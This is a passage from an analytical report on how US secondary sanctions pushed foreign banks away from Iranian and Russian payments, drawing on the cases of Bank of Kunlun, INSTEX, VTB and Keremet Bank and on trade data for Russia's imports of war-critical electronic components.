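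The penalty cut Kunlun off from the dollar system and left it specialised in the business that Washington wanted to stop. But it also concentrated that business in one bank, so an Iranian importer with a supplier in China depended on Kunlun and faced its fees and delays. The Treasury could still have gone further by blocking Kunlun fully or pressing its shareholder. In late 2018, when American sanctions returned, Kunlun reportedly told customers that it would stop taking most Iranian payments, and later limited itself to trade that the sanctions allowed.

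The connection continued after that retreat. Iran International, a news outlet, reports that the Treasury later sanctioned the company behind an Iranian messaging system for banks. The system was meant to bypass conventional banking controls and help Iranian banks work with sanctioned banks such as Kunlun.

### Relief that the banks did not trust

Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, which began in January 2016. The United States suspended most of its secondary sanctions, the EU ended its embargo, and SWIFT reconnected most Iranian banks. Oil exports rose back above 2 million barrels a day within the year.

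The large banks mostly stayed away from Iran. American primary sanctions remained, so Iran still could not clear dollars in New York, and dealing with the Revolutionary Guards still risked secondary sanctions. European banks had also paid heavily for earlier violations. In 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving money through the United States for customers in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. In 2016 John Kerry, then Secretary of State, encouraged European banks to take legitimate Iranian business. Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer, answered in the press that HSBC had no intention of doing so. Levey was Cohen's predecessor at the Treasury and had spent years telling banks to leave Iran.

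The BNP Paribas case makes it harder to judge how much secondary sanctions achieved. The bank was fined for breaking primary sanctions, which applied because its payments ran through New York. A European bank that dropped Iran after 2014 may have feared a similar fine more than the penalty Kunlun suffered. Either fear was a reason to leave, so we cannot tell from the banks' retreat how much each one contributed.

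President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, and by November the US had fully restored its sanctions. This time the EU did not join in. It still supported the deal and had no oil embargo on Iran, but European refiners stopped buying Iranian oil, and SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks without a European order to do so. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in spring 2018 to well under 1 million by 2020.

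### INSTEX

France, Germany and the United Kingdom tried to keep some trade alive with a company called INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, which they set up in Paris in January 2019. Its purpose was to let companies trade without sending money between Europe and Iran. Suppose a German company sells €1 million of medical equipment to a hospital in Tehran, and an Italian company buys €1 million of pistachios from an Iranian exporter:

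1. The Italian company pays its €1 million to INSTEX instead of to the Iranian exporter.
2. INSTEX pays that money to the German company, which has now been paid for its equipment.
3. In Iran, the hospital pays the equivalent in rials to a sister company of INSTEX.
4. The sister company pays the pistachio exporter.

All four companies have settled their accounts without any bank moving money across the Iranian border, so there is no dollar payment for a New York bank to stop.

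INSTEX completed its first transaction, a sale of medical goods, in March 2020. Its owners closed it three years later without having built any regular trade. Hilgenstock's explanation is that companies "could not risk losing access to the US financial system" and gave up their Iranian business even though Europe still supported the nuclear deal. INSTEX could not remove that risk, because secondary sanctions apply to the transaction and its parties, whatever the payment route. A German manufacturer with American customers had as much to lose by trading through INSTEX as through an ordinary bank. An EU law that forbade companies to obey the American sanctions did not change their minds either.

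Two other factors may have limited INSTEX. The three governments accused Iran of obstructing transactions for political reasons. The scheme also needed European purchases from Iran to offset European sales, and there were few such purchases once refiners stopped buying Iranian oil. Iran's other exports, such as pistachios, could not offset many sales of machinery. INSTEX might have stayed small even if no company had feared US Treasury sanctions. Still, it offers the clearest evidence that a payment system outside the dollar is not enough when its intended users need the American market.

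### Banks, embargo and lost income

Iran's oil exports fell and it had difficulty buying foreign machinery partly because banks refused payments. But governments also banned trade outright, and the loss of oil income would have reduced the imports Iran could afford even if banks had processed its payments.

The period from mid-2010 to the end of 2011 shows the effect of pressure on banks alone, because CISADA was in force without a European embargo or a US penalty on oil payments. Oil payments became awkward, but crude exports barely changed. The causes of the fall in exports in 2012 and 2013 cannot be separated in this way, because the embargo, the insurance ban, the SWIFT cut-off and the new threat to banks all came within seven months.

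The second fall is more informative because there was no European embargo after 2018, so European refiners had only American measures to fear. But the United States threatened not only banks but also anyone who bought, shipped or insured Iranian oil. The period is therefore good evidence for the power of secondary sanctions as a whole, but weaker evidence for the power of those that work through banks.

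Comparing Iran's suppliers is more useful than looking at its total imports. Between 2011 and 2013, EU exports to Iran fell by about half. Chinese exports, which included a lot of machinery and electronics, dipped in 2012, recovered in 2013 and jumped in 2014, after an interim nuclear agreement had eased some of the sanctions. A fall in Iran's income should have reduced its purchases from both by similar proportions, so income was not the only cause. But the comparison doesn't show the effect of bank sanctions alone, because the EU had also banned some equipment sales and the February 2013 rule pushed Iran to spend its Chinese oil money in China. Chinese suppliers had also been gaining on European ones before 2012, so bank sanctions probably sped up an existing shift.

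China did not replace the lost European exports the second time. Its own exports to Iran fell by about half between 2017 and 2019, and European exports also fell steeply. Either Iran's loss of oil income or Kunlun's retreat would explain the fall in China's exports. The two causes may well have reinforced each other, since a small fall in one payment channel's capacity matters more when a country has few others.

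### The campaign of 2026

The United States again put pressure on foreign banks after it and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. On 14 April the Treasury warned that it was ready to impose secondary sanctions on foreign banks that supported Iran, and it sent letters to China, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Oman asking them to cooperate. Washington Examiner's *Treasury threatens foreign banks aiding Iran with ‘Economic Fury’ sanctions* (2026) also cites an estimate by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity. FinCEN estimated that Iran moved at least $9 billion through correspondent accounts in the United States in 2024, using front companies in Hong Kong and the Emirates.

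That estimate is awkward for the Treasury because the payments went through American banks, which evidently saw only a trading company in Hong Kong. Iran's "shadow banking" system depends on such companies, which hold accounts at ordinary foreign banks and pay suppliers on Iran's behalf.

The Treasury launched a wider campaign, "Operation Economic Outcast", on 24 August, after the June memorandum's 60 days for talks had run out. US Treasury's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day* lists nearly 60 new sanctions targets and five sectors of the Iranian economy newly exposed to sanctions: digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping. OFAC can now sanction anyone, anywhere, for operating in Iran's technology sector, without first linking them to a weapons programme. According to Orrick's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), this widened the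 pool of possible targets but added little to OFAC's existing powers, and its main purpose was to signal where enforcement would come next. In terms of the bank's calculation, it was an attempt to raise p.

The Treasury then acted against three banks in under three weeks:

- On 28 August FinCEN proposed to bar the five Emirati branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank, from US correspondent accounts. Orrick reports the allegation that they had processed about $1.8 billion for 103 companies that may belong to Iranian shadow banking networks. FinCEN used a money-laundering law for this, and Orrick notes that many earlier targets of that law closed before the measure against them became final.
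- On 4 September OFAC sanctioned a small Turkish investment bank and two subsidiaries, as Shakil, Lawder and Shalal (2026), in *US sanctions Turkish bank, two subsidiaries in latest pressure on Iran*, reported.
- On 14 September it sanctioned VTB, Russia's second-largest bank.

VTB had opened offices in Iran and correspondent accounts with sanctioned Iranian banks over the previous three years. *US hits major Russian bank VTB with Iran-linked sanctions* (Wendel, 2026) adds that it had built a system for settling trade in rials and roubles and had worked to move billions of dollars in frozen Iranian assets. Like Kunlun, VTB had little reason to refuse Iranian customers because it had already lost its access to dollars. The United States had blocked it in February 2022 over Ukraine.

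The new designation therefore had little further effect on VTB itself and mainly affects other banks. The Jerusalem Post's *Russian VTB Bank sactioned for Iran deals bypassing US sanctions, Treasury announces* (2026) reports the Treasury's warning that foreign institutions that keep dealing with VTB now run a greater risk of secondary sanctions. A Chinese bank that accepts yuan from VTB's Shanghai branch for Russian electronics is now also exposed to sanctions under the Iran programme, which Washington has been enforcing more actively than the Russian one.

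The legal basis for the designation is Executive Order 13902, which President Trump signed in January 2020 to target sectors of Iran's economy. Some websites wrongly cite Executive Order 14114, which, as the US Treasury has explained, concerns Russia. The mistake is easy to make because VTB's entry on the sanctions list also refers to the Russian secondary sanctions. OFAC's *Iran-related Designation; Issuance of Amended Venezuela-related General License and Frequently Asked Question* (2026) kept that older reference when it added a tag for Executive Order 13902 and an address in Tehran.

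The campaign is hard to judge by Iran's income because a US naval blockade has been stopping the country's oil since April. Hilotin's *Iran oil exports collapse* put the fall in exports at 89% by June, before Economic Outcast began. By November they had fallen to almost nothing, according to gCaptain's *Iran Oil Exports Near Zero But Peace Deal Not Likely, FGE Says* (2026), though Arab News' *Iran ships some LPG, jet fuel despite US blockade, data shows* (2026) describes concealed shipments of other fuels. The size of the collapse is evidence that Iran was still selling substantial amounts of oil before the blockade, despite nearly eight years of renewed sanctions pressure on banks, buyers and shippers.

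China had taken more than 80% of Iran's oil shipments. Shortly before a planned visit by President Xi, Tang and Amiri (2026) reported in *Trump's new economic squeeze on Iran has a big challenge* that, as of late August, the administration had avoided sanctions on major Chinese banks with links to the US financial system. Sanctions experts interviewed by Raufoglu in *What If China Doesn't Play Ball?* thought the campaign could work only if Washington acted on its threats. The autumn's targets fit the earlier pattern: a small Turkish bank, the Emirati branches of an Egyptian bank, and a Russian bank already under sanctions.

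FinCEN's later figures don't show a collapse in shadow banking either. Shalal (2026) reports in *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks* that the bureau identified nearly $15 billion of activity potentially linked to it between January 2025 and August 2026. Over 20 months, that is close to $9 billion a year, about the same rate as the estimate for 2024. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of payment, and both include only what banks noticed and reported. The later figure also ends just as Economic Outcast began. In November the Treasury sanctioned two dozen exchange houses and front companies, including some in the Emirates, Türkiye and Hong Kong.

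### From oil to chips

Oil suits this kind of pressure unusually well. A large tanker carries about 2 million barrels, worth $140 million at $70 a barrel, and satellites can follow it. One state company controls most of Iran's sales. In 2012 American officials could check a country's import figures to see whether it was buying less Iranian crude, then decide whether to spare its banks from sanctions. Officials could not have run the same system for chips, because customs codes group microcontrollers with far more powerful processors, and distributors in Hong Kong may resell a box of either several times before it reaches Iran or Russia.

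The payments differ just as much. The targets of 24 August included Sweet Ocean, a Hong Kong company that the Treasury accused of buying laser optics and other sensitive equipment for an Iranian military university. A Chinese associate had arranged the purchase of an accelerometer, an instrument used to guide missiles. Four other Hong Kong companies had each sent Sweet Ocean and its network tens of thousands of dollars. At $50,000 each, it would take 2,800 such payments to match the value of one tanker of crude. A Hong Kong bank is far less likely to notice a payment of that size among its ordinary electronics business, and a sanctioned buyer can cheaply replace the company that sent it.

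Payments for components can also be much smaller in total than payments for oil. Kunlun was conspicuous because it had to handle payments for a large share of the trade between China and Iran. A missile programme might pay for its imported electronics through a few accounts at a provincial bank. AI processors are a partial exception because orders for them are far larger.

The Sweet Ocean case offers some support for acting through banks. According to the Treasury, three of the four paying companies were also fronts for Iran's shadow banking networks, and the fourth operated within the network of a sanctioned exchange house. The same accounts moved money for the wider economy and paid for missile parts. A bank that closed them over suspicious oil money would also have interrupted the component purchases, without needing to identify what was being bought.

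## Did banks in third countries stop handling Russian payments?

Many of the largest banks in third countries stopped handling Russian payments in 2024, at least direct ones, and Chinese banks were still a serious obstacle for Russian companies in late 2026. Yet the United States appears to have used Executive Order 14114 against only one foreign bank, a lender in Kyrgyzstan. Russia's total imports fell much less than one might expect from the banks' refusals, and Chinese exports to Russia grew by more than a fifth in the first half of 2026.

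### The banks' retreat

The first signs of disruption came from Turkey, where payments to and from Russia ran into trouble as soon as President Biden signed the order on 22 December 2023, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2024). Turkish buyers had difficulty paying for Russian crude oil, which the order did not explicitly target, and Russian buyers had difficulty paying for Turkish goods. In early February the Kremlin acknowledged that Turkish banks had tightened their rules for Russian clients. On 16 February Elvira Nabiullina, governor of Russia's central bank, spoke of additional difficulties with settlements, according to bne IntelliNews' *Indications grow Turkey-Russia trade hit by tightened US sanctions*.

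Wally Adeyemo, the US Deputy Treasury Secretary, described a similar decline in flows between Russia and Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan. He told Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal (*Exclusive-Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows*) that large banks, "from their CEOs on down", had asked for meetings to find out how to keep their access to the dollar. Adeyemo gave no figures and had an obvious interest in reporting success. Nabiullina's admission is better evidence because she had no such interest.

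China's large banks followed in the spring. *Putin goes to China; US sanctions affect Chinese and Russian bilateral trade* (2024), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies (BOFIT), summarises press reports that Bank of China, China Construction Bank and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) were refusing payments from sanctioned Russian companies. Banks also asked buyers and sellers for extensive documents about the goods, which caused long delays. Many banks, including ICBC, had stopped accepting even yuan payments from Russian companies, and some had ended their Russian business entirely.

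A Chinese bank that refuses a yuan payment is probably worried about secondary sanctions, because primary sanctions seldom reach payments in yuan. European banks, by contrast, may have left Iran partly for fear of primary sanctions.

Banks pulled back further after 12 June 2024, when OFAC extended the threat of secondary sanctions to dealings with anyone blocked under its main Russia order. Within two weeks, Bank of China's Russian unit had suspended operations with US-sanctioned Russian banks, according to The Moscow Times' *Bank of China Halts Payments With Sanctioned Russian Lenders* (2024), which cites the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The unit was the second-largest Chinese bank in Russia, with about $6.7 billion in assets, and specialised in yuan payments between the two countries.

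*Russia's weak spot*, a commentary from the Warsaw research centre OSW, adds that the unit's net assets fell by about 40% from April and that it stopped clearing yuan trades for the Moscow Exchange after the United States sanctioned the exchange. ICBC's Russian unit took over the clearing under temporary American licences that were due to expire on 12 October. ICBC was therefore handling yuan for a sanctioned exchange while refusing yuan payments from ordinary Russian companies. The licences explain the difference and suggest that the bank was following American rules closely.

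Bank of China and other Chinese state institutions also stopped working with the Shanghai branch of VTB, which had been central to payments between Russia and China until the United States sanctioned it in June. Some importers had started paying through the Emirates after Chinese banks turned them away, but from late August banks there rejected payments for Chinese electronics when the final customer was Russian. Banks in Armenia and Kazakhstan also refused more Russian payments. Most of the rejected money went back to the payer. Small and medium-sized importers suffered most because they lacked the lawyers and accountants to find other ways to pay.

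In Kyrgyzstan, four banks (Bakai, Demir, Optima and Keremet) reduced or stopped their dealings with Russian banks during 2024, according to The Moscow Times (2025). The Kyrgyz central bank defended the restrictions on the grounds of money-laundering law and customer checks. Russia accounted for more than 90% of the country's cross-border payments, so the four banks gave up a lot of business.

No public source counts how many payments banks refused in any of these countries. Most of the evidence consists of press reports and complaints from importers, and OSW says the scale is difficult to estimate. But the reports are consistent, and they continued long after the first ones appeared. In June 2026 Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank, described "constantly occurring gaps" in the payment system. He said payments now had to pass through extra intermediary banks, which often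 rejected them without a detailed explanation, according to *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?* (Ma, 2026).

Five months later Bloomberg reported that the yuan's share of payments for Russian exports had fallen to 22%, half its 2024 peak. Meduza's *Russia’s plan to replace the dollar with the yuan failed* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's findings that some payment channels to China still worked, though none was certain, and that many transactions went through intermediaries instead of directly through banks. Charter'97's *Bloomberg: The Kremlin Faces An Unexpected Problem* (2026) cites an estimate by the company STT Logistics that fees and commissions could reach 15–20% of the value of a payment to China.

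The yuan figure measures what Russian exporters receive, which also affects importers because export earnings supply much of the yuan they spend in China. Until mid-2024 Russia earned more yuan from exports than it spent on Chinese goods, but by the end of 2025 it was spending more than it earned. Roubles filled much of the gap, making up 69% of export revenue from Asia. Russian officials present this as a sign of the rouble's strength, and some of the shift may well have been voluntary. But Russia had spent two years making the yuan its main foreign currency, and it seems unlikely to have abandoned that effort if Chinese banks had been processing the payments.

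### What happened to trade

Russia's imports dipped and then recovered, rather than collapsing as they would have if third-country banks had stopped handling Russian payments altogether. Chinese exports to Russia fell by about 16% year on year in March 2024, the first fall since 2022, and OSW describes a double-digit decline across March and April. By August, Chinese exports to Russia were 10% higher than a year earlier.

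BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026) extends the figures to 2026, as does *The Military Economy Has Contracted Dutch Disease* (2026), an analysis by Re:Russia, a research group that studies the Russian economy. The changes below are relative to the same months of the previous year, except in the third row.

| Period | Chinese goods exports to Russia | Russia's total goods imports | Source |
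|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2024 | −3% | – | BOFIT |
| January–August 2024 | Almost unchanged | About −8% | OSW |
| 2024 and 2025 combined | – | −2.2% | Re:Russia |
| January–March 2026 | Almost +22%, to $27.7 billion | +6%, to $66.9 billion | Re:Russia |
| January–June 2026 | Over +20%, to $61 billion | – | BOFIT |

The 2026 figures for China come from Chinese customs, and BOFIT's half-year total confirms that the first-quarter jump was not a one-off. The figures for total imports are harder to compare because the 8% fall comes from Russia's balance of payments, while Re:Russia uses customs data. A rough comparison suggests that much of the early loss was temporary. China's trade with Russia did contract in 2025, however.

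Some other suppliers' exports to Russia fell more. Turkey's fell by a third in the first quarter of 2024, to $2.1 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*. Over the first seven months, exports from Turkey, Armenia, Kazakhstan and the European Union each fell by roughly 20%, according to OSW, while Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan sold more to Russia in the first half of the year.

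Weak Russian demand would have hurt most suppliers at once, so it cannot easily explain why Turkish sales to Russia fell by a third while Chinese sales barely moved. Nervousness among Turkish banks can explain the Turkish fall. Chinese banks were nervous too, but Chinese exports recovered within months, perhaps partly because small Chinese banks with no other international business took on some of the payments.

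Changes in car sales make it harder to judge how much the banks affected Chinese exports to Russia. Russians rushed to buy Chinese cars in 2023, before their government closed a tax loophole in April 2024, which left fewer buyers for the next spring. Demand fell just as banks were refusing payments, so the banks alone cannot explain the dip in exports in March and April. Car exports fell again in 2025, after Russia raised its recycling fees on imported vehicles, then rose by 150% in the first half of 2026, to 448,000 vehicles. Changes this large can move total exports even when banks' behavior stays the same. The recovery went well beyond cars, though. Chinese exports of electrical equipment rose by 32% and chemicals by 26%, while mechanical machinery rose by only 2%.

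High interest rates also held imports down. The Russian central bank's main rate had reached 19% by September 2024, which discouraged households from buying on credit and companies from investing in foreign equipment. Retail sales growth slowed from 8% to 4% in 2025. A factory might have postponed buying a Chinese lathe because its bank loan was too expensive, even if a Chinese bank would have accepted the payment.

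A stronger rouble offset the added payment costs. According to Re:Russia, the rouble strengthened from 102 to the dollar to 79 within about a year, and reached 71 by the end of May 2026. A $100 part would have cost an importer 10,200 roubles at the old rate and 7,100 at the new one. Even with 20% added for payment costs, the top of STT Logistics' range, the part would cost 8,520 roubles at the new rate, less than before. Russia also had more to spend, since the price of its Urals crude rose from $41 a barrel in January 2026 to $94.90 in April as the war in Iran disrupted supplies from the Gulf.

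Some of the growth may barely involve the banks that screen company payments. Chinese exports in a residual customs category almost quadrupled in the first quarter of 2026, from $480 million to $1.78 billion, accounting for about a quarter of the total increase. Andrei Gnidchenko, a Russian economist cited by Re:Russia, says these are largely personal goods imported under simplified procedures. The increase appears to be linked to visa-free travel, which has brought back small traders who shuttle across the border.

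The trade figures therefore cannot be used to count the payments banks refused, but they do limit how large the effect could be. By 2026, Russian importers as a group could afford whatever the refusals cost. A threat of sanctions that adds 15–20% to the price of a purchase can be a heavy burden for a small importer and still leave most of the country's trade intact.

### The banks that Washington punished

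The United States has sanctioned thousands of people and companies over Russia, but very few banks in third countries:

- **Keremet Bank, Kyrgyzstan, 15 January 2025.** OFAC (2025) blocked it under section 11 of Executive Order 14024, the section that Executive Order 14114 added. The ground was the broader of the two in that section, which concerns business involving Russia's military-industrial base.
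- **Six foreign subsidiaries of Gazprombank, 21 November 2024.** Retail Banker International lists Luxembourg, Hong Kong and Cyprus among their locations. OFAC acted under Executive Order 14024 and blocked the Russian parent at the same time.

The Gazprombank subsidiaries are a weak example of secondary sanctions because they belonged to a Russian bank. The United States had blocked foreign subsidiaries of other large Russian banks in a similar way since 2022. Keremet is the only clear case of a third-country bank that lost its access for serving Russian customers. OFAC also sanctioned a bank in Türkiye in September 2026, but the accusation concerned Iran.

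On the day it blocked Keremet, OFAC also sanctioned 15 entities and one individual over a system of clearing platforms in Russia and China that settled payments for sensitive goods. Willkie (2025), a law firm, explains that OFAC sanctioned them on a different legal ground, for operating in Russia's financial services sector. Because these were specialised payment platforms, a commercial bank in Shanghai could read the action as a warning without concluding that OFAC was ready to sanction a bank like it.

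Keremet is a test of how far a threat can work without punishment. Hilgenstock writes in a policy note for the KSE Institute (2025) that the threat makes foreign companies choose between compliance and financial ruin, which in most cases leaves them no option but to comply. Two Russian academics, Natalya Pomozova and Artyom Semenov, go further and conclude that "simple threats are enough" to make Chinese banks refuse payments from Russia in any currency. Their article appears in Naked Capitalism's *US Secondary Sanctions “Have Seriously Damaged” Russia-China Bilateral Cooperation*.

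The timing supports the claim that the threat alone made large banks cut back. Bank of China, ICBC and many Turkish banks did so in the almost 13 months between the executive order and the action against Keremet, before the Treasury had punished any bank under the new power. The claim is still slightly exaggerated, because banks saw the United States punish many others during those months. It blocked the Moscow Exchange and VTB's Shanghai branch, widened the threat, and sent officials to Turkey and the Emirates to repeat it.

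The threat of secondary sanctions did not deter Keremet, a Kyrgyz bank. The US Treasury said that since at least the summer of 2024 the bank's officials had worked on a scheme to evade sanctions with Russian officials and Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian bank with ties to the defence sector. Keremet was also one of the four Kyrgyz banks that reportedly restricted Russian transactions that year. If both accounts are right, a bank could turn away ordinary Russian customers while secretly serving one with ties to the defence sector, and counting the banks that announce restrictions would overstate the effect on military purchases.

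Keremet said it would challenge the US sanctions, according to Reuters' *Kyrgyz lender Keremet Bank to appeal after being hit with US sanctions* (2025). One immediate effect was that the bank's Visa cards worked only on its own machines, Interfax (2025) reported. Interfax also reported that the sanctions did not affect the stability of the country's foreign exchange market.

The Kyrgyz government then required all cross-border rouble transfers to go through a single bank, Capital Bank of Central Asia, under an order that took effect in April 2025. The Insider's *Kyrgyz state bank connected to fugitive Moldovan oligarch suspected of sanctions evasion* reported that the state had taken full ownership of the bank just beforehand. One bank now took the risk for the rest, as Bank of Kunlun did in China. Britain sanctioned Capital Bank in August 2025, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Britain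 Imposes Sanctions on Kyrgyzstan’s Capital Bank, Other Entities* (2025). The United States does not appear to have done the same. The sanctions on Keremet closed one channel and may have frightened other banks, but they did not end rouble payments through Kyrgyzstan.

### Does an unused threat fade?

The action against Keremet came five days before President Biden left office. The Trump administration imposed no major new sanctions on Russia until 22 October 2025, when it targeted the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil. FREE Policy Briefs' *U.S. Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil* explains that the measures also exposed the two companies' foreign customers to secondary sanctions. A month later Tom Keatinge, a sanctions specialist at the British defence institute RUSI, said in its *West is ‘missing obscure sanctions that could set back Russia’s war machine’* (2025) that governments had done little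 to enforce the threat of secondary sanctions.

CEPA, a Washington think tank, says American designations have slowed to "an inconsistent trickle". OFAC has also removed some companies from its Russia list, including Futuris FZE, a company in the Emirates, in March 2026. The Treasury had previously found that a sanctioned Russian company used Futuris to buy equipment for making microelectronics. Euromaidan Press notes that OFAC gave no reason for this or the other removals that month. More removals followed in June, and in October the president waived the new sanctions law before its penalties took effect.

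Märtens, an expert interviewed by UK Defence Journal, argues that such signals destroy deterrence because companies that deal with sanctioned parties "grow emboldened" once policymakers openly rule out a threat. In the simple model of a bank's decision, this lowers the probability of punishment, so we would expect banks to return to Russian business, starting with those that had the least to lose.

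The reports from 2026 give little evidence that banks had resumed handling Russian payments. Vedyakhin complained about unexplained rejections almost 17 months into the new administration, and Bloomberg reported continuing payment problems in November, after the waiver. Chinese exports were growing fast by then, but the growth in rouble payments and intermediaries suggests that importers had found ways to pay without the large banks, which had not resumed this business.

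One reason may be that, in the same model, even a very small risk of punishment deters a large bank. Washington's Iran campaign, which included sanctions on VTB in September 2026, also reminded banks that they could be sanctioned, although *US issues sanctions on Turkish bank* (Amiri and Wilks, 2026) describes an administration reluctant to penalise Iran's major trading partners. The European Union has begun listing Asian banks as well. A Chinese bank that refuses a Russian payment in late 2026 may be responding to any of these, so its refusal does not prove that the threat in Executive Order 14114 still deters banks as much as it once did.

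Banks also have to consider later administrations. OFAC sanctioned Keremet for "having conducted or facilitated" significant transactions, wording that covers past conduct. If a bank accepts a suspicious payment while enforcement is lax, a future Treasury could use the record of that payment against it. A few years of lax enforcement are therefore a poor reason for a bank that expects to need dollars for decades to resume handling Russian payments.

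## Did fewer electronic components reach Russia, and at what price?

Russia has bought far fewer war-critical components since 2022 and has paid Chinese sellers much more for them. The steepest fall in purchases came in the spring of 2022, almost two years before the United States threatened foreign banks with sanctions, so the threat cannot explain it. There is weaker evidence that the threat had an effect of its own. Indian sales collapsed in September 2024, soon after a warning to Indian banks, but Chinese prices did not jump when President Biden signed the order that made the threat.

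### Before the threat to banks

Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, give the most detailed account of Russia's wartime imports. They collected the export bans of 35 countries by hand, covering about 6,000 ten-digit product codes, and matched them to Russian customs records. They analyze imports by pairs of product and country, such as roller bearings from Germany. The pairs that governments later banned had made up 36% of Russia's imports by value.

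Imports of these goods might have fallen without any ban, since the war also disrupted transport and demand. The study therefore compares them with imports that no government banned, a method called difference-in-differences. In simplified form:

effect = (banned imports after ÷ before) ÷ (other imports after ÷ before) − 1

Egorov and colleagues found that after the invasion, imports of banned goods fell by an average of 55% relative to other imports. In a hypothetical example, if banned imports fell from 100 to 36 while other imports fell from 100 to 80, the effect would be 0.36 ÷ 0.80 − 1, or −55%. By December 2023, the relative fall had reached nearly 72%. The results were similar when they compared newly banned goods with goods not yet banned.

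This comparison excludes China, Turkey and other countries friendly to Russia because they sold more of the banned products after Western sellers left. That increase was nearly 150%, according to a separate estimate. To find the net effect, the study then added up each product's imports from all countries. Total imports of the banned products fell by 27% relative to other products, so friendly countries had made up about half of the loss.

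Company accounts also suggest that fewer components reached Russia. Russian firms that had relied on the banned imports lost 14% of their revenue compared with other firms, and those in science and technology lost about 20%. The value of their government contracts fell by 31%. If smugglers had brought in large quantities that customs never recorded, these firms should have done better.

The data end in December 2023, the month of the executive order, so the study measures the effect of export controls, not of the threat to banks. Its method would also have missed much of the threat's effect, because the estimates control for anything that affects all of one country's exports to Russia at the same time, as a general refusal by that country's banks would. The study does measure the sales from friendly countries that had replaced half of what Russia lost, and these were the sales the order was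 meant to reduce.

### War-critical goods since 2022

The 27% figure covers thousands of products, many with no particular military use. The fall was larger for the fifty CHP codes. Risinger and colleagues find that Russia's imports of these goods dropped to well under half of their pre-invasion average as soon as the controls took effect, and stayed below half for an extended period. The sanctioning countries had supplied more than half of these imports before the war, and their direct sales nearly disappeared.

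China's share of imports rose from about 25–30% to 75–85%, but total imports shrank, so Chinese sales grew proportionally less than China's share. For example, if total imports halved while China's share rose from 25–30% to 75%, Chinese sales would grow by only 25–50%. Some of the growth in sales reflects higher prices.

The results vary a great deal by product:

- **Processors and other integrated circuits.** China did not replace Western suppliers here. In the July 2026 edition of the tracker by Risinger and colleagues, Hong Kong takes over their role, both in processors and controllers (8542.31) and in a neighbouring code for other circuits. Even so, Hong Kong's monthly sales of tier 1 circuits hardly match what Dutch sellers alone had shipped before the war, about $20 million a month in 2021.
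- **Power converters.** China replaced nearly all of the lost Western supply and accounted for 95% of reported sales in 2025.
- **Bearings and other mechanical parts.** Russia found new suppliers in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and total imports probably fell little.
- **Computer-controlled machine tools.** This is the only tier in which Russia's imports have grown since the controls began.

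*The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) shows that the value of Russia's trade in processors and controllers, transistors and printed circuits was clearly lower in 2024 than in 2021, in both Russia's records and those of its trading partners. Part of the fall in tier 1 may reflect earlier stockpiling, since Dutch sales had jumped to $63 million in December 2021, two months before the invasion.

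*Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) is more pessimistic for the sanctioning countries, finding that other suppliers had fully made up for the lost trade in two thirds of strategic products. This need not contradict the tracker, because the figure counts products without weighting them by value, so a minor lens counts as much as the entire trade in processors. Russia could replace most of the products and still lose most of the value if the ones it failed to replace were the expensive ones.

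None of these totals isolates what the banks did after December 2023. For that, a sudden change in one country's sales is more useful.

### India in 2024

In an average month of 2023, India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million of tier 3.A goods, the group of electronic components that also includes servers. Sales took off in early 2024. Risinger and colleagues give these monthly values:

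| Month | Indian sales of tier 3.A goods to Russia | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Average month, 2023 | $1–10 million | |
| June 2024 | $69 million | OFAC widens the threat to foreign banks |
| July 2024 | – | Wally Adeyemo reportedly writes to the Indian Banks' Association |
| August 2024 | $137 million | India is second only to China |
| September 2024 | $7 million | |

Sales fell 95% from August to September, which the tracker presents mainly as evidence of the power of secondary sanctions. But sales had peaked in the month after the letter, so if the letter caused the collapse, it took effect with a delay.

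A delay is plausible because customs officers record goods when they leave, which may be weeks after the buyer paid for them. An exporter who expected trouble with the bank also had a reason to ship outstanding orders quickly, which could explain why August was so high. But the figures would also fit a few large contracts that ended in August, since servers are expensive enough for a few orders to move a monthly total of this size.

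The tracker's other explanation, that Russia and India were trying to balance their trade, fits the rise better than the fall. Russia was selling India much more, mostly oil, than it was buying, so balancing the trade meant buying more Indian goods. That goal gave neither side a reason to stop almost all purchases of electronic components within a month.

Malaysia offers a partial check on the effect of Adeyemo's letter, which went to Indian banks and not Malaysian ones. Malaysian sales of bearings and other tier 3.B goods to Russia also peaked in August 2024, at $20 million, and then fell below $1 million a month for most of 2025. The two countries sold different goods but their sales peaked in the same month, which suggests a common cause. OFAC's June guidance is a good candidate because it applied to banks everywhere. If the guidance was the cause, the letter may have mattered less than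 its timing suggests.

The executive order was already in force when India's sales to Russia took off in early 2024, so the threat of sanctions did not stop them for more than half a year. It may even have helped cause the rise, since Turkish and Chinese banks were refusing Russian payments by then and importers needed other suppliers. If so, part of the September collapse only reversed a shift that the threat had helped cause.

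The threat to banks probably caused much of the collapse in Indian sales. The other explanations don't account well for how quickly sales fell. Bank records would show whether this is right. If Indian banks began rejecting payments for electronics in July or August while still processing payments for medicine and tea, it would be much less likely that sales fell because contracts happened to end.

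It is also unclear how much of the lost trade Russia recovered elsewhere. Thailand's reported sales of CHP goods to Russia reached a record $32 million in February 2025. That is about a quarter of the monthly trade India lost, though the goods may have differed.

### What Russia paid

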